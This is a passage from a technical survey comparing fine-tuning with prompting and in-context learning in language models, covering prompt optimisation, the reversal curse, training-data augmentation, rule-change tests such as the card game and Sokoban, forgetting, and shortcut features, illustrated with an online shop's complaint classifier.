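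Some recent results that favour fine-tuning come from ID tests. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares models on 2,000 records from a database of terrorist attacks. The weakest fine-tuned model classified 72.9% correctly, and the best zero-shot model, Gemini Flash, 65.9%. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 36 hate-speech datasets. It averaged 70.3 on 17 tasks from those datasets, against 55.3 for GPT5-mini. Part of that gap may reflect labelling conventions. The training prompts name categories such as "hateful" without defining them, and a model that hasn't seen a dataset's labels has to guess how its annotators applied them. Both results are good evidence for fine-tuning on a task with plenty of labelled data, but neither measures performance after a distribution shift.

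The two methods can also be combined by fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain solved examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes tests of this approach on Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning alone often beat in-context learning with as few as 10 to 100 examples, and the combined method did at least as well as the better of the two. A team that has labelled examples and can train a model should probably include the combined method in its comparison.

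### Treating the prompted model fairly

Researchers often spend days tuning a training run and then compare the result with the first prompt they wrote. Bo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models*, provide figures that show how much this can matter. They tried four methods that search for better prompts and also fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5 models. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters:

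| Test | Plain prompt | Best of four optimised prompts | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.4% | 32.7% | 41.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 51.6% | 75.1% | 61.4% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 19.9% | 43.9% | 43.2% |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading questions) | 36.8% | 84.8% | 82.7% |

On CosmosQA, SFT beat the plain prompt by 46 points and lost to the best optimised prompt by 2. Much of the plain prompt's deficit may come from formatting, because the scoring required an exact match. The third column slightly favours prompting, since it shows the best of four methods, chosen after the results were known, and some of the methods used a stronger proprietary model to write the prompts. Even so, comparing SFT with the plain prompt alone would have exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning on all of these tests.

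An optimised prompt is not free of the risks of training. Bo and colleagues write the two methods as versions of one problem. Here M is the model, p the prompt, θ the weights, and L the loss on N training examples:

$$\text{Prompt optimisation: } \min_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M_{\theta}(p, x_i),\, y_i\big) \qquad \text{Fine-tuning: } \min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(M_{\theta}(p, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

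Prompt optimisation changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed, and fine-tuning does the reverse. Both fit the training examples, so both can overfit them. A prompt of a few hundred words can store far less than billions of weights, which limits overfitting but doesn't rule it out. If the shop tries 20 prompts on 50 complaints and keeps the best, part of the winner's score will be luck, as it is when choosing the best of several checkpoints. A prompt can also become too specific to its training examples. An automatic search on last year's complaints might add the line "If the customer mentions a refund, answer billing", which would raise the ID score and lower the score on the "refund" test set. The shop should therefore choose prompts on one set of complaints, report scores on another, and run the optimised prompt on every OOD set.

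How much the wording matters depends on the model. Piccolo and colleagues wrote four versions of their question and changed the order of the four emotions so that each appeared once in every position. GPT-6 Luna's score varied between versions with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and a second run suggested that much of this was ordinary variation between runs. For Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, the standard deviation was 7.3 points, and the best and worst versions were 31 points apart on one dataset, so a comparison based on one prompt means very little for such a model. The small model picked whichever emotion came first about 36% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased model. It also gained 6 points when the instructions were in the same language as the posts.

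The selection and order of solved examples in the prompt also affect accuracy. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 61.7% on RTE with in-context learning, while its best run reached 66.8%. The fair comparison is between this average and the average of several fine-tuning runs, because comparing one method's best run with the other's average favours the first method.

Fine-tuned models also depend on their prompts. Bo and colleagues found that a poor training prompt could push SFT below prompt optimisation on HotpotQA. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which covers offensive language in Danish, reports that fine-tuned models did not always do best with the question format they were trained on. Some fine-tuned Mistral models collapsed when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. A fair test therefore runs both the prompted and the fine-tuned model under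 several prompts and reports the average and the spread for each.

Both methods need the same rule for handling answer format. An evaluation can compare the probabilities of the allowed labels, as Mosbach's team did, or let the models generate freely and count anything that isn't exactly one label as an error. The second option is closer to real use, but it favours the fine-tuned model, which has been trained on the format. Reporting invalid answers separately shows how much of a gap comes from format alone.

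Reasoning is harder to equalise. Piccolo's team turned it off for GPT-6 Luna to keep the model's speed and token use comparable with the other systems, so the model might have scored higher with reasoning on. A model fine-tuned on bare labels will usually answer at once, even if the prompt allows reasoning first. The shop could make both models answer directly, or fine-tune on answers that include reasoning and give both models the same token limit. If the shop compares a prompted model that reasons with a fine-tuned one that doesn't, it should report the extra tokens next to the scores.

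### What to match

Comparing the two methods under unequal conditions is sometimes reasonable. A team that can't fine-tune a closed model has good reason to compare prompting that model with fine-tuning a smaller one. But each condition that differs changes what the comparison measures.

| Condition | If it is the same for both methods | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What does fine-tuning do to this model's OOD performance? | Which of these two systems works better? |
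| Labelled examples | Which method makes better use of these examples? | Is it worth collecting the extra examples? |
| Tuning effort (prompts tried, training settings tried) | How good is each method after equal work? | How good is one method at its best against the other with less work? |
| Data for choosing prompts and checkpoints | With ID data only: which method copes better with a shift that nobody prepared for? With a few separate OOD examples: which adapts better to a known shift? | Is it worth having target data for one of the methods? |
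| Inference budget (prompt length, reasoning tokens) | Which method is more accurate at a given cost per answer? | Is the extra accuracy worth the extra cost? |

The total cost of the two methods is difficult to match because, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning is expensive during training, while in-context learning is expensive with every answer. Sixteen solved complaints of 100 tokens each would add 1,600 tokens to every prompt. At 1,000 complaints a year, that is 1.6 million extra tokens, which may well cost less than a training run. At 10 million a year, it is 16 billion extra tokens, and fine-tuning could be cheaper even if the two methods are equally accurate.

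## Comparing facts given in the prompt with facts trained into the weights

The comparisons so far tested whether a model can learn a task, such as labelling complaints, from solved examples. Teams also adapt models to new facts. Suppose the online shop wants a model to answer customers' questions, and its catalogue includes the sentence "The Marlow kettle replaced the Brightwell kettle". The shop can put the catalogue in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. A customer with the old kettle may then ask "What replaced the Brightwell?", which reverses the order of the catalogue's sentence, and other questions will require combining two catalogue entries. Both versions of the model received the same information, so a difference in their answers shows which method makes it easier for the model to draw conclusions that the catalogue doesn't state.

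### Experiments with invented words

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran this kind of test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They invented the facts so that pretraining could not supply the answers. They compared fine-tuning the model on the documents for 200 to 1,000 steps with putting the documents in the prompt of the instruction-tuned model and telling it to answer from them. For the largest datasets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the facts were partly redundant and longer prompts caused interference.

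The simplest dataset has 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten examples with different opening words. The test uses two statements, "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The researchers count the statement the model finds more probable as its answer, as Mosbach's team did with single words, and never show it the two as a list of options. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.02 to the first and 0.01 to the second is right. A model that has only learned the phrase "more dangerous than" will choose the second statement and be wrong.

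A second dataset has 69 syllogisms. One reads "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Every troff is a glon and every glon is a yomp, so every troff is a yomp. The test item begins "The relationships between yomp and troff are:" and the team scores six possible continuations, which combine "all", "some" or "no" with the two orders of the nouns. Only "All troff are yomp" counts as correct, and guessing would give about 17%. ("Some troff are yomp" also follows if any troff exist, so the model has to prefer the strongest conclusion.)

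The richest dataset consists of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts copy a real hierarchy, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the examples below, "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded.

| Split | In the training articles | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A fact about gruds | The same fact in new words, in the same direction |
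| Reversal | Gruds are a type of abmes | Abmes include gruds |
| Syllogism | Gruds are abmes; abmes are rony | Gruds are rony |
| Held-out category | Only the parent category of gruds | Everything that follows from it |

The wrong options are hard to dismiss. "Gruds are zept" might be one, where "zept" is a true description of some other category.

The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning was widest on a dataset of fictional celebrities that the team borrowed from an earlier study. After training on sentences that put the name first, the fine-tuned model scored near zero at matching descriptions to names, while the model with the facts in its prompt was nearly perfect. In-context learning had a smaller lead on the invented comparisons. The vocabulary may be part of the reason, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also reduced in-context performance considerably.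 On the syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance but much worse than in-context learning.

The in-context advantage was moderate on the articles and almost disappeared for held-out categories, which stayed hard for both methods. Plain fine-tuning produced some correct reversals here, probably because other facts supported the same answer. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles with birds without reversing anything.

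All these results come from one model family, and within it the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with in-context learning than with plain fine-tuning on some splits, including syllogisms. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap between prompting and fine-tuning in another family, Qwen 2.5, using 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y and asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Models with 3 billion parameters or more did well with the news in the prompt and poorly after fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models did poorly even with the news in the prompt.

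### The reversal curse

The celebrity dataset comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always had the name first, some always had the description first, and a third group appeared in both orders to help the models learn that such facts are reversible. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

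| Order in the training sentence | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order | Reverse order, with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The last column comes from a model that was not fine-tuned. It received only the one relevant fact and three solved examples, so it had much less to search through than Gemini. Fine-tuning did no better with larger models, more data or other training settings.

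This may be because training on a sentence with the name first teaches the model to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. Raising the first probability need not raise the second.

Lampinen's near-zero score needs further explanation, because guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25%. Half the celebrities in that training set appeared in both orders, so their names sometimes came after a description. The correct names in the test never did. Fine-tuning taught the model that certain names follow descriptions, and it chose those names regardless of the description. A score far below chance is therefore evidence of a learned preference and doesn't measure how much the model learned about the correct name. A fairer test would offer only names that had appeared equally often in the same positions.

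Two other results show that this preference is only part of the problem. Berglund's team tested 12 fine-tuned models and found no significant difference in any of them between the probability of the correct name and that of a random one. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce every celebrity's name on request, with no description, so that all the names had been targets. After plain fine-tuning, the model still failed on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each.

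Whether a model can answer reversed questions seems to depend on whether it has had to predict the name from its description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used training methods that hide part of a sentence and have the model fill it in. BERT-Large then correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about the celebrities, and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0%. When the name was never hidden, both fell to 0%. In the models that succeeded, the representation of a fact was no closer to its reverse than to various other facts, as if the model had stored the two separately.

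GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each order appeared in its training data. The asymmetry won't arise for facts that pretraining text states in both orders, so the shop should expect it mainly with new or obscure facts.

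### Adding inferences to the training data

Since the model could draw these conclusions in context, Lampinen's team had a language model write them down, then fine-tuned on this text together with the original documents. In one prompt, the team provided a single sentence and requested rephrasings and reversals, with examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, they provided the whole training set and one target document, and requested every conclusion that follows from reading them together.

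Fine-tuning on augmented data did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity tests, and better on the invented comparisons and syllogisms and on many of the article tests. A prompted model has to find the relevant sentences in a long context and combine them while answering. Augmentation combines the facts beforehand, one document at a time, so the fine-tuned model only has to recall a stated conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues add that training may make the nonsense words more familiar, which would also favour fine-tuning.

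However, augmentation changes what the test measures. If the training data now include "glon are less dangerous than femp", the reversed question is in-distribution. Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether the model had become better at reversing and combining new facts or had only learned the extra ones. They trained it on two separate sets of invented facts and generated inferences for only one. On the other set, augmentation brought no measurable improvement over plain fine-tuning.

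The same team also tried RL, rewarding the model for correct answers after it had written out relevant facts from memory. This training did carry over to the second set. It came close to in-context learning on syllogisms but stayed well behind on reversals where the model had no other way to reach the answer. In one successful case, the model listed celebrities it remembered and checked each one's description until it found a match, which works only if the model recalls the right name.

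The layout of the training text matters too. Park's team had models write questions and answers about each news item, then trained the models on them. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models almost level with in-context learning. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the training example showed the news item before the question, because the answer was then easy to predict and the weights hardly changed. The derivative of the loss −ln p with respect to the correct token's raw score is p − 1, so its magnitude is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 0.05 but only 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.98. This may also be why Lampinen's team got better results from augmented documents when they split them into single sentences.

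In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) point out that augmentation requires someone to guess which questions will matter later. They instead propose keeping the documents and retrieving the relevant ones into the prompt when a question arrives. This worked well in their experiments, but they used an oracle that always supplied a relevant document, and the shop's own search would sometimes fail to find one.

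### Where in-context learning fails

The facts in these experiments were new, but the types of reasoning required, such as reversing a comparison or chaining two statements, are common in any large model's pretraining data. In-context learning is less reliable when the type of reasoning is itself new.

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, so they controlled all of the training. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on) of a different function. One model saw only linear functions, another only quadratic functions, and a third only small neural networks. Each model could learn a new function of its own kind from the examples in its prompt, with almost no error.

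Each model behaved as if it were fitting the kind of function it had trained on, even when given a different kind. On quadratic data, the error of the model trained on linear functions approached that of an ordinary linear model fitted to the same examples. For example, in one dimension, if y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly around zero, the best line through the origin is flat, so the model would predict 0 for every input no matter how many examples it received.

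A model trained on all three kinds did about as well on new kinds, such as cubic functions, as the best of the three single-kind models. Wang's team analysed this choice mathematically for a simplified case with several groups of linear functions. Let π_α and π_β be the shares of two groups in pretraining, and let the same symbols with a tilde be their weights in the prediction after the model has processed the prompt:

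$$\frac{\tilde{\pi}_\alpha}{\tilde{\pi}_\beta} = \frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\exp(\Psi_\mu + \Psi_w)$$

Ψ_μ shifts weight toward the group whose training inputs look more like those in the prompt, and Ψ_w shifts it toward the group that fits the prompt's examples better. If the groups were equally common in pretraining and the two terms add up to 2, α gets about 7.4 times the weight of β. The examples can greatly change how much weight each group gets, but they can't add a group that was missing from pretraining.

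Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found better generalization under a milder shift. Their main tasks were all linear, y = w·x, where w is a direction in ten dimensions. They trained each model only on directions within an angle φ of a fixed pole, then tested it on directions across the whole sphere. When φ was below about 120°, the models did well only on directions like those in training. When φ was larger, they did equally well on all directions, including those near the opposite pole. With noisy labels, the change occurred at about 135°.

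The number of different training tasks also mattered. With too few, models memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the trained region. With many similar tasks, models generalised only within that region. They generalised across the whole sphere only when the tasks were both numerous and varied.

In ten dimensions, an angle of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so training left out only a small part of the possible tasks. But the switch came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where 120° covers 75%. The two studies are compatible, since Goddard's team changed the coefficients of a linear function and Wang's team changed the kind of function.

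### From small transformers to large language models

Thresholds such as 120° don't carry over to large language models, because there is no agreed way to measure the angle between summarising and translation, and nobody can list all the tasks in a pretraining corpus. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, also object that small models of this kind train directly on in-context learning, whereas language models acquire the ability by predicting ordinary text. They found that LLaMa-7B's in-context learning differed from gradient descent in several ways, including its sensitivity to the order of the examples.

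Some evidence from larger models supports the broader finding that in-context learning relies on operations practised in pretraining. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B words whose labels came from a random linear map of the model's own word vectors. With ten possible labels, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. It did much better when the same word–label pairs recurred in the prompt, so that it only had to look them up. But people rarely define tasks by random maps of word vectors, so this result is weak evidence about how a model would handle a new complaints policy written in plain English.

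Models also struggle to use new information from the prompt in more natural tests. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that even leading reasoning models could not reliably use new patterns defined in the prompt. The best model in *CL-bench* (2026), GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of 1,899 tasks based on new material in realistic contexts. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times, so the figure is probably too low for current models.

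Breaking a new task into familiar steps may help. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows in theory that a model can handle a task missing from pretraining if a plan divides it into subtasks that were present. The errors add up, so if each of four steps fails at most 5% of the time, the whole plan fails at most 20% of the time. Wang's team asked Llama-3-8B for labels spelled backwards, such as "evitisop" for "positive", but the model tended to reverse the input word instead. Asking for the label first and then its reversal would turn this into two familiar steps.

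### What the fact tests leave out

Experiments with invented facts test only how well a model can use information it has certainly received, not the running cost of long prompts. If the 2,200 articles average 150 tokens each, the full set adds 330,000 tokens to every question and the one-eighth sample adds about 41,000. A larger set might not fit in the prompt, and interference can lower accuracy well before the prompt is full.

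The tests also provide little evidence about tasks that a model learns from thousands of examples, such as sorting complaints. Lampinen and colleagues began to study this in a limited way with "derivatoids", an invented procedure that rewrites mathematical expressions, for example turning bˣ into xᵇ and "sin" into "meep". They tested new combinations of rules that the model had seen separately. In-context learning generally did better with few examples, but its scores hardly changed as more were added, while fine-tuning kept improving. So the shop could reasonably keep its catalogue in the prompt and still fine-tune a model on its 5,000 labelled complaints.

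## Finding out why a fine-tuned model fails on a changed task

Suppose the online shop runs its new-rule test, in which disputes over delivery charges go to the delivery department instead of billing, and the fine-tuned model gets only 22% of them right. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model's ability to understand complaints, or the model may understand them as well as before but still apply last year's rule. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes, which need different remedies. Training on examples with varied instructions would probably get the model to follow the new rule, but it would do little to restore a lost ability.

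The same ambiguity lies behind a dispute over one of the best-known results on fine-tuning, published in January 2025.

### A collapse under a new rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, under one rule and tested it under another. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24 and uses each card's value exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training. In the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt says so. One hand consists of an ace (which counts as 1), a 3, a king and a 6:

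| Rule | Values | A correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a king counts as 10 | 1, 3, 10, 6 | (3 × 10 − 6) × 1 = 24 |
| Test: a king counts as 13 | 1, 3, 13, 6 | (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 |

If a model gives the first formula in the test, its arithmetic is right, but the scoring program rejects it because the hand contains no 10. A sample answer in the paper has the opposite fault. It correctly uses 13 for the king, but its formula, (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, equals 34. Both answers count as failures.

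The other task, V-IRL, is to navigate real cities. In the text version, the model reads a route and a description of its surroundings, then chooses the next action. The turn actions are compass directions in training ("north", "southeast") and relative directions in the test ("left", "slightly right"). One route begins with a right turn to face northwest, so the correct action is "northwest" in training and "right" in the test. An over-trained model in the paper answered "northwest" in the test, although the prompt listed only relative directions.

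Chu and colleagues began with a stage of SFT, which stabilised the format of the model's answers. From that checkpoint they continued with SFT in one run and with RL in another, using equal amounts of compute. These are the scores under the new rules:

| OOD test | Shared SFT checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
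| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores give the share of hands solved, while the navigation scores give the share of individual steps the model got right. If errors were independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete a ten-step route about 43% of the time.

The starting scores come from a model that had already been through SFT, so the experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. When the team applied RL to the card game without the SFT stage, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured responses (in one case it started a Python program). RL also failed to restore the accuracy of a checkpoint that SFT had reduced to getting less than 1% of steps correct. The paper gives no score for prompting the original model, so its results don't show whether either kind of fine-tuning beats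 prompting.

The card result is hard to interpret because the test changes both the rule and the difficulty. Every test hand contains at least one face card, which is sensible, since about a third of random hands have none and so have the same values under both rules. But the model then has to calculate with 11, 12 or 13, and no number above 10 appeared in training.

The printed examples of test prompts also state the new rule at the top but the old one in a line of the answer template. If the real prompts had the same line, they contained conflicting rules. This could have lowered both the RL and SFT scores, but it wouldn't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

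Finally, the test allowed up to five attempts per hand, with feedback after each. RL training used this procedure, while SFT in the main experiments used single correct answers. RL's OOD gain was 5.99 points with ten attempts and only 0.48 points with one. The team also tried SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and feedback, and the OOD score still fell. They concluded that SFT itself caused the drop, not the data. However, those transcripts varied the attempts but kept the same face-card rule.

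### Validity and the fake environment

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang et al., October 2025) repeated the card experiment with two text models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. It also added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and can't pull them. The training puzzles have one box on a 6 × 6 grid, and the model answers "up", "down", "left" or "right". The OOD prompts rename the moves, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4, but don't change the puzzle, so the difficulty stays the same.

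The collapse reappeared. Success under the new instructions usually rose briefly during SFT and then fell to almost zero, while success under the training instruction stayed high, with Qwen on the card game the only exception. The team's card prompts state the current rule in both places, so a contradictory line can't have caused the collapse on that task.

They then scored validity separately from success. An answer is valid if it obeys the new instruction, whether or not it solves the puzzle. In numbered Sokoban, any answer from 1 to 4 is valid, even if the move is a bad one. In the card game, a valid answer gives the face cards their new values and forms a legal equation, so (1 + 6) × 3 + 13 would be valid but unsuccessful. Most answers were valid early in training, but validity then dropped rapidly as the models increasingly broke the new rule.

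Low validity doesn't reveal whether a model could still solve the puzzle. To find out, Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment, which works as follows:

1. The prompt shows an ordinary puzzle and states the new rule, such as "1 = up".
2. The model answers, for example with "up".
3. The scorer applies the old rule. It accepts "up" if that is the right move and rejects "1".

In the fake environment, a model that follows the prompt will score zero, and one that ignores the renaming will score as well as it did in training. Llama solved 90% of the fake Sokoban puzzles, 92% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the puzzles with correctly scored numbers. Qwen solved 93%, 98% and none, respectively. On the card game, Llama scored 68% in the fake environment and 71% under the training rule. These models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered as if the instruction had not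 changed.

A fine-tuned model can fail on a changed task because the SFT loss covers only the training examples, which all state the same rule. A model that reads the rule and one that ignores it can reach the same loss, so training doesn't favor the one that reads it.

Qwen solved only about a quarter of the hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7. It scored 1% in the fake environment, so it wasn't applying the old rule, and its low score needs another explanation. It had also learned the original game less well, with 61% success.

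It helps to read the scores under the two rules together:

| Score under the new rule | Score under the old rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model follows the new instruction |
| Low | Close to the ID score | The model ignores the instruction but keeps the ability |
| Low | Low | Unreadable answers, harder inputs or a lost ability |
| High | High | The two rules agree on most of the test items |

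Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning won't show whether a model ignores a rule. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per run, and then measured how much each model's performance varied across paraphrases. Fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation by roughly 54 to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and had no clear effect at 8 billion. A model whose output depends little on the instruction will perform consistently when only the wording changes, so the shop's model could do very well on the new-wording test and fail on the new rule.

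A fixed template is less risky if its important parts vary between examples. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a single template to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. The distribution and its parameters differed between examples, so the models had to use this information. They still outperformed the base models in all 12 cases when the prompt was reworded.

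### Varied rules and written reasoning

If a constant rule is the problem, varying it during training should help. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words in every example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. For the card game, they used several values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three or 7, 8 and 9. They also trained models on chains of thought, with and without varied prompts. These are Llama's success rates:

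| Test | Fixed prompt, answers only | Varied prompts | Chain of thought | Both | RL after brief SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as in training | 92% | 91% | 99% | 99% | 43% |
| Sokoban, numbered moves | 0% | 91% | 43% | 95% | 28% |
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 grid and two boxes | 8% | 12% | 24% | 30% | 2% |
| Cards, as in training | 71% | 82% | 96% | 97% | 92% |
| Cards, face cards count as 7 | 0% | 72% | 93% | 93% | 83% |
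| Cards, face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 0% | 6% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Cards, a number from 14 to 19 in the hand | 2% | 4% | 80% | 82% | 65% |
| Cards, five cards | 1% | 0% | 18% | 23% | 37% |

Varied prompts nearly solved the problem in tests where only the instruction changed. They barely helped with harder puzzles, and they raised the score on the rule that Chu's team had tested from 0% to only 6%. The score was just as low when a hand contained a number from 14 to 19, and none of the varied rules gave a card a value above 10, so unfamiliar numbers seem to be the remaining obstacle. The fixed prompt therefore explains only part of the original card result, and the paper's claim that prompt diversity resolves the earlier failures is too strong for this test.

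Chain of thought removed most of that obstacle. It also fixed the failure on the new card rules, even without varied prompts, perhaps because writing out a solution requires turning each card into a number before calculating. In Sokoban, with chain of thought alone, Llama scored 43% on numbered moves and 21% on moves named with arbitrary symbols. Combining chain of thought with varied prompts gave the best or joint best result on every test in the table except five cards, where RL scored highest.

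The results don't quite show that SFT can match RL without RL's help, because the chains of thought came from Qwen3-8B after RL training on the same tasks, and the team kept only those with correct answers. RL was also a weak baseline on Sokoban, where Llama reached just 43% on the ordinary puzzles. For every method, the team chose the checkpoint with the best average over these same tests, which inflates the scores. The table doesn't include a prompted model, but one would presumably have done badly, since the models rarely earned a reward before SFT, according to the paper.

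Other researchers also blame the data more than the method. Ren and colleagues point out that the original study trained without long chains of thought. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the source and amount of SFT data can close the gap with RL.

### Hidden and erased abilities

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, studied the same card game and navigation task but interpreted the decline differently. OOD accuracy peaked early in SFT and then fell while ID accuracy kept improving. Because the answer format had settled well before the peak, they attributed the later fall to a loss of reasoning ability. But a correctly formatted answer can still follow the old rule and count a king as 10. Without a score under that rule, the accuracy curves can't show whether the model lost reasoning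 ability or ignored the instruction to use the new rule.

They tested Qwen-2.5-7B on ordinary benchmarks during SFT on mathematics. Between the best OOD checkpoint and the last, its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 61.4% to 52.1%, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 67.1% to 65.7%. That suggests more damage to instruction following than to reasoning. However, its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, also fell by more than 7 points.

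When a task's rule changes, answers can be scored under both the old rule and the new one, but many failures involve no old rule. A recovery test can be used instead. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, and within 150 training steps its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test recovery, they retrained the model for one pass on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model at that point, and to 96% when they did so after all the training on new people. The retraining data didn't contain the test answers, so the model must have kept the facts.

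The test is less conclusive for a skill, because a few examples may be enough to teach the skill from scratch. The original model should therefore get the same short retraining as a control. If it starts from an equally low score and improves just as much, the fine-tuned model's recovery is little evidence of whether it had kept the skill.

One training run can also both hide old facts and erase them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on new facts that overlapped with only some of the old ones. Its recall of the remaining old facts collapsed, partly recovered although they never reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded. The collapse came from a shift that moved all the old representations in the same direction and left their relative positions mostly intact, while the erosion came from separate changes to individual facts that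 accumulated. A score from a single checkpoint therefore doesn't show whether a missing fact is hidden or erased.

### Shortcuts and distorted features

A fine-tuned model can also fail because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that varied together with the label in training, whereas a model that ignores a constant instruction has missed something that never varied. The shop's model would be using a shortcut if it answered "billing" whenever a complaint mentioned a refund. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that such correlations affect both fine-tuning and in-context learning. A prompted model could learn the same shortcut if every solved billing example in its prompt mentioned a refund.

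To identify a shortcut, the team edits the suspected cue without changing the correct label. For example, the shop could add "I'm not asking for a refund" to 100 product complaints. If 30 answers switch to "billing", and only 3 switch when the shop adds "I ordered it in March" instead, the word "refund" is causing the switches. A challenge set such as HANS applies the same logic to word overlap, but someone has to guess the shortcut in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the guessing. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. Edited versions of the texts then show whether a pattern changes the classifier's answers.

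Fine-tuning can also distort useful features that a model acquired in pretraining. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied this in image models with a new output layer. A simple invented case shows the mechanism. Let the model predict

$$\hat{y} = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained weights, and v is a new output weight that starts at 0. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already found b₁ = b₂ = 1. If training changes only v, it ends at 1 and the model is right on every input.

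Suppose training changes all three weights, but x₂ is 0 in every training example. The gradient for b₂ contains the factor x₂, so b₂ does not change. The weights v and b₁ grow together until their product is 1. With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1, which gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The model fits the training data perfectly, but on the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1, because the output weight v has adapted to a feature that changed only in its response to x₁.

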